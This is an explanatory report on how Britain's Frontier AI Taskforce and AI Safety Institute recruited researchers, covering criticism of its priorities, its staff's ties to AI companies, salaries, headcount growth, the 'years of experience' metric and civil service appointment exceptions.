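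Some people closer to the field had similar worries about priorities. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher who had mostly worked on extreme risks, told TIME that attention to them had perhaps "gone too far". She thought British policymakers were neglecting more diffuse harms, such as inequality and damage to democracy, and urged officials to involve AI ethics experts in the summit. Her concern is harder to dismiss than the polemic from The Citizens because she took extreme risks seriously. Computer Weekly reported that a panel at the Royal Society made a comparable complaint about existential risk on 25 October.

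Hogarth replied that much of his agenda was not about distant risks. He had warned about superintelligent AI in a newspaper essay before his appointment, but in TIME's *Ian Hogarth* he said the Taskforce would prioritise near-term risks. For example, he said, better coding tools would also help people carry out cyber-attacks. After the summit, Clifford told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that he regarded unacceptable bias in an AI system as a safety risk too.

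The government also consulted people outside the Taskforce's usual circle. The reviewers of *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper for the summit, included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about exaggerated claims for AI. But the reviewers only commented on the paper and did not decide what the government studied. Chowdhury's arrival, announced on the day the Byline Times article appeared, was a stronger reply to the charge of uniformity, though it became much weaker when she left.

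AISI's ties to the companies became closer as it grew. Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from DeepMind, and Summerfield had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. People with this experience know how developers build and test models, but they may also bring the developers' assumptions. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he joined the government believing that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He later decided that this was "a bad take", and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks that company safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of ideas, partly because of groupthink. His change of mind while working for the state is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the team.

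### Where they went next

Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024. Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in AI state capacity, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Rajkumar later became a vice-chair leading the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a visiting fellow at Oxford and a PhD candidate at Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*.

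Krueger returned to academia and advocacy in early 2024. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and holds a research chair at Mila. Gal and Summerfield were still Research Directors in May 2024, when the AI Safety Institute published its fourth progress report.

Leung rose furthest within government. She became AISI's chief technology officer in May 2024, seven months after joining, although Markson wrote in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she left OpenAI to take that post. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She reported to him and to the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

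By then her work went well beyond testing models. When she gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026, the AI minister credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across Britain. The Cabinet Office announced her as AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the 2026 AI Taskforce, and she took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

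Irving left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 but did not start until April 2024, two months after Hogarth announced his appointment. Within days of starting, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies would make at the Seoul summit. He helped set up a team on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He later became Chief Scientist and advised most of the institute's research teams.

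In 2026 Irving announced that he would leave AISI for family reasons and return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to continue advising AISI and invited experienced researchers to apply for his job. That year 80,000 Hours introduced him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligent AI.

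## How did a government department hire AI researchers, and how fast did the team grow?

The biggest obstacle was pay. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that he was asking people to join the public sector when companies were offering them ten times as much. Baroness Harding accepted that AI researchers were expensive, but said that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them", and Hogarth asked her how many there should be.

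Civil service pay bands limited what Hogarth could offer any one person, however much money he had left. The top salary in early adverts for AISI was £135,000 a year, and at that rate £100 million would pay about 740 researchers for a year.

He gave no figures to support the tenfold gap. Ten times £135,000 is £1.35 million, and The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* cites a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers over $1 million. So the gap is believable for the most sought-after people, but probably too large for a typical engineer. Leung did take "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI, according to Perrigo's *Jade Leung* (2024).

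### What the Taskforce offered instead

"We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report. Recruits would join a team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, the first in any G7 government. He admitted that researchers also valued the prestige of the leading companies and what they could learn there.

He therefore also promised good working conditions. In September he wrote that researchers in government should have the same resources for safety work as they would at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies would provide deep access to their models, and Downing Street's data science team would help with computing power.

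The access was narrower than this suggested. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials had agreed the phrase "early or priority access" with the companies but none of the technical details. The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The companies refused. Officials decided they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests.

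AISI was able to do useful work, and by January 2025 it had tested at least three frontier models before their release. But Irving told TIME that some experiments were still possible only inside the AI companies, at least with the access AISI had then. The promised computing power also took time to arrive. In October 2023 the University of Bristol had not yet built Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that Hogarth expected to change what his researchers could attempt.

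The Taskforce could be flexible about hours and contracts. Gal kept his Oxford post, and other researchers came on loan from their employers. DSIT's *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, an undated advert from AISI's early days, specifies at least four days a week for at least six months, with some time in Whitehall. Secondments were welcome, so researchers could do a period of public service without giving up a career in industry.

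When Hogarth became chair in June 2023, he publicly asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch, and the Taskforce posted an online expression-of-interest form. Someone unconnected to the Taskforce copied his appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. Personal networks also helped. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth thanked researchers who had been telling their contacts to join and others who had lobbied company leaders on the Taskforce's behalf.

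By late October the unit was also advertising on LinkedIn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two vacancies, for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer, but gives no salary for either.

### The salaries on offer

No salary advertised in 2023 seems to be publicly available. The earliest figures are in The Stack's undated article, which is probably from early 2024 because it describes a safeguards vacancy like one that AISI was advertising that February. Salaries ranged from £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000.

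DSIT reached these figures by adding an allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. The Stack gives the example of the Safeguard Analysis Lead, whose base pay of £54,710 and allowance of £50,290 to £80,290 would total £105,000 to £135,000. At the top of that range, the allowance would make up more than half of the total.

The allowance was worth slightly less than ordinary salary because it did not count towards a pension. DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024) offers at least £85,000, of which £42,495 is base pay, plus an employer's pension contribution of £11,473, which is 27% of the base pay alone.

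Pay later rose a little. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) gives a range of £65,000 to £135,000, depending on grade. AISI's *Research Director*, a 2025 advert, lists £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff, with more possible for that post.

### How fast the team grew

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. He published headcounts less regularly.

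| Date | Total years of experience | Researchers | Growth in years since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | – |
| September 2023 | Over 50 | 10 | About 17-fold in 11 weeks |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not published | Threefold in under 8 weeks |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23, perhaps not the whole team | 12% in about three months |
| May 2024 | Not published | Over 30 | – |

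The 17-fold increase started from one person, so it is less dramatic than it looks. Going from one researcher to ten in a summer was still quick for a government department, particularly when the candidates had better-paid alternatives. In September the researchers averaged about five years of experience, which suggests a fairly young team with a few senior members.

The team's size in October is unclear. Hogarth announced that he had "tripled the capacity of our research team", but he was measuring total years of experience and did not publish a headcount. At September's average experience per researcher, 150 years would mean about 30 researchers, yet in February Hogarth wrote that AISI had "onboarded 23 technical researchers". The autumn recruits may have been much more experienced, or the October total may have included part-time advisers and people on loan whom he left out in February.

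Official pages also differ on whether the 23 researchers were new. Hogarth's report on GOV.UK does not describe them as new, but the summary on the AI Security Institute's website, *Third progress report*, refers to "23 new researchers" since October. I doubt that all of them joined after the October report. The team's total experience rose by only 18 years between November and January, so 23 newcomers would have brought less than a year each on average, unless some very experienced people left. Krueger and Chowdhury did leave, but their departures probably don't explain such a low figure. The 23 were more likely the whole technical team.

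In September Hogarth had also planned to expand the team "by another order of magnitude", without giving a date. Tenfold growth would have meant about 100 researchers, or 500 years of combined experience. Eight months later the AI Safety Institute had over 30 technical researchers, and Hogarth's target in February had been only 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. AISI passed 100 technical staff by June 2026, though that may include software engineers who would not have counted as frontier AI researchers in 2023.

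### Was years of experience a good measure?

Hogarth introduced the measure cautiously in September, writing that "if this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI", the Taskforce had increased it by an order of magnitude. By October he was saying that the unit had promised to hold itself accountable for it, and in February he called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator). He published no figure for it in the May 2024 report.

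The main problem with counting the team's total years of experience is that it measures who is in the team, not what they do. A professor with 20 years in the field adds as much to the total as ten recruits with two years each, although ten people can run more experiments. The total also doesn't measure how good the tests were.

Hogarth also did not define the frontier AI experience he was counting, so readers cannot tell whether it included a PhD or work on older kinds of machine learning. Nor did he explain how he counted part-time staff. If he included Gal's full career while Gal was still working at Oxford, the total overstated how much of Gal's expertise the government could use.

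The team's combined experience also grows when nobody joins. Over three months, 23 researchers gain nearly six years between them, so if Hogarth updated everyone's record, the passage of time could account for about a third of the 18-year rise between November 2023 and January 2024.

Still, I think it was a reasonable measure for the first few months. In June 2023 the government had almost nobody who understood these systems from the inside, and a headcount would have rewarded hiring beginners. A new unit also has little finished work to count. The measure was easy to understand, and Hogarth kept publishing it when growth slowed to 12%. It became less useful once AISI was testing models, because outsiders could then reasonably ask about the tests.

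### How the civil service rules allowed it

Departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. The independent Civil Service Commission enforces this rule, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets it exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. Officials call an exempt appointment an "appointment by exception".

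The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can approve many of the more junior cases themselves, for up to two years, and the Commission audits them afterwards. According to training slides from the Civil Service Commission (2023), a department needed the Commission's approval in any of these cases:

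- It wanted to extend an appointment beyond two years.
- It wanted to use another exception for the same person within 12 months.
- The post was at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, the rank of director, or above.
- The salary reached the bottom of the Pay Band 2 range, whatever the rank.

The last condition matters for AI researchers, who can earn a director's salary without managing anyone.

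Neither Hogarth's progress reports nor the Commission's later account of its work with AISI names the hiring route the Taskforce used in 2023. Hogarth wrote only that the unit played "by the same rules as the rest of government". Temporary appointments and secondments would fit the fast hiring and short contracts, and the rules already allowed both. So the Taskforce probably used exceptions, but this is an inference.

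The evidence is much better for 2024. DSIT's advert for a UX engineer that August lists "Temporary (not fair and open)" among the contract types. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request shows 13 appointments by exception across the department in July and three in August. The department said that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for AISI with skills the civil service lacked, but it did not say how many.

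AISI also went to the Commission in 2024 with a more ambitious request, described in the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The best AI candidates were used to going from application to starting work in about a week. To help AISI compete, the Commission tried out "Class Approvals", which work like this:

1. The department makes a business case for a type of job before it has chosen anyone. DSIT argued that AISI had an urgent goal and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.
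2. The Commission sets conditions on the roles and the selection process. AISI's process had to include technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The department can then hire people who meet the conditions without asking the Commission about each one.
4. It reports its appointees to the Commission regularly. Every six months the Commission publishes those at Pay Band 2 level or above, leaving out names that must stay confidential.

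At first the Commission allowed AISI only a few of these appointments. It raised the limit after AISI improved its processes and reporting, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 33 people across government, including 15 AISI appointees notified between April and October 2025. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments, while everyone else was on secondment. The AISI appointees included its heads of testing and alignment, but also research and software engineers, who probably appear because of their pay rather than their rank.

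### Speed or open competition?

AISI makes a strong case for hiring quickly. A good researcher with several offers may not wait months for a government department, and the Taskforce had only 19 weeks between Hogarth's appointment and the Bletchley Park summit. A temporary contract also limits the damage from a bad hire. Kate Owen, chief executive of the Civil Service Commission, said the Commission had helped "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. That may well be right, but the Commission was describing its own scheme, and it did not say how quickly AISI now hires or how many candidates AISI turns down.

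Open competition gives people without connections a chance, makes it harder for managers to favour their friends, and lets the public see that appointments are fair. These advantages are easy to overlook in a hurry. Fairness was a concern for the Taskforce, which recruited partly through personal contacts in a small field and faced complaints that its members thought too much alike.

In August 2024 the Civil Service Commission (2024) wrote to the heads of departments about exceptions, citing public interest in several recent appointments and the importance of trust. It then reviewed the exceptions that departments had approved for themselves in July and August. It found fewer than usual and was largely satisfied with the process, but asked departments to justify each exception clearly and challenge requests more firmly. When it checked again in December 2025, only about half of the organisations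 had fully carried out its recommendations.

"Not fair and open" is a legal description and does not mean AISI hired in secret. The institute advertised the UX engineer's job publicly and interviewed candidates for jobs under Class Approvals. I think exceptions were easy to justify in 2023, when the unit needed a few specialists before a fixed date. They are harder to justify at an established institute that can plan its hiring, especially for senior posts.

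### Size and pay in 2026

AISI had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert for one of its two most senior posts. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advert from that spring, gives a total of around 250. It isn't clear from the adverts who is counted, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the institute shrank. The deputy director would run a specialist recruiting team that approaches people at frontier AI companies and start-ups.

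The June adverts were for a Director and a Chief Research Officer, who would lead the institute as equals but on very different pay. The Director would earn between £100,000 and £162,500, while the AI Security Institute's advert *Chief Research Officer* offers £230,000 to £240,000. The Chief Research Officer's pension contribution of £66,631 is calculated on the full £230,000, whereas the UX engineer's in 2024 was not calculated on full salary.

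The research chief would therefore earn more than the director general responsible for the whole institute. DSIT had advertised the director general's job earlier in the year at £174,000, according to Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

AISI recruited for both June posts through fair and open competition. For the Chief Research Officer post, it also left open another route for candidates who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules, if they got the necessary approvals and passed security vetting.
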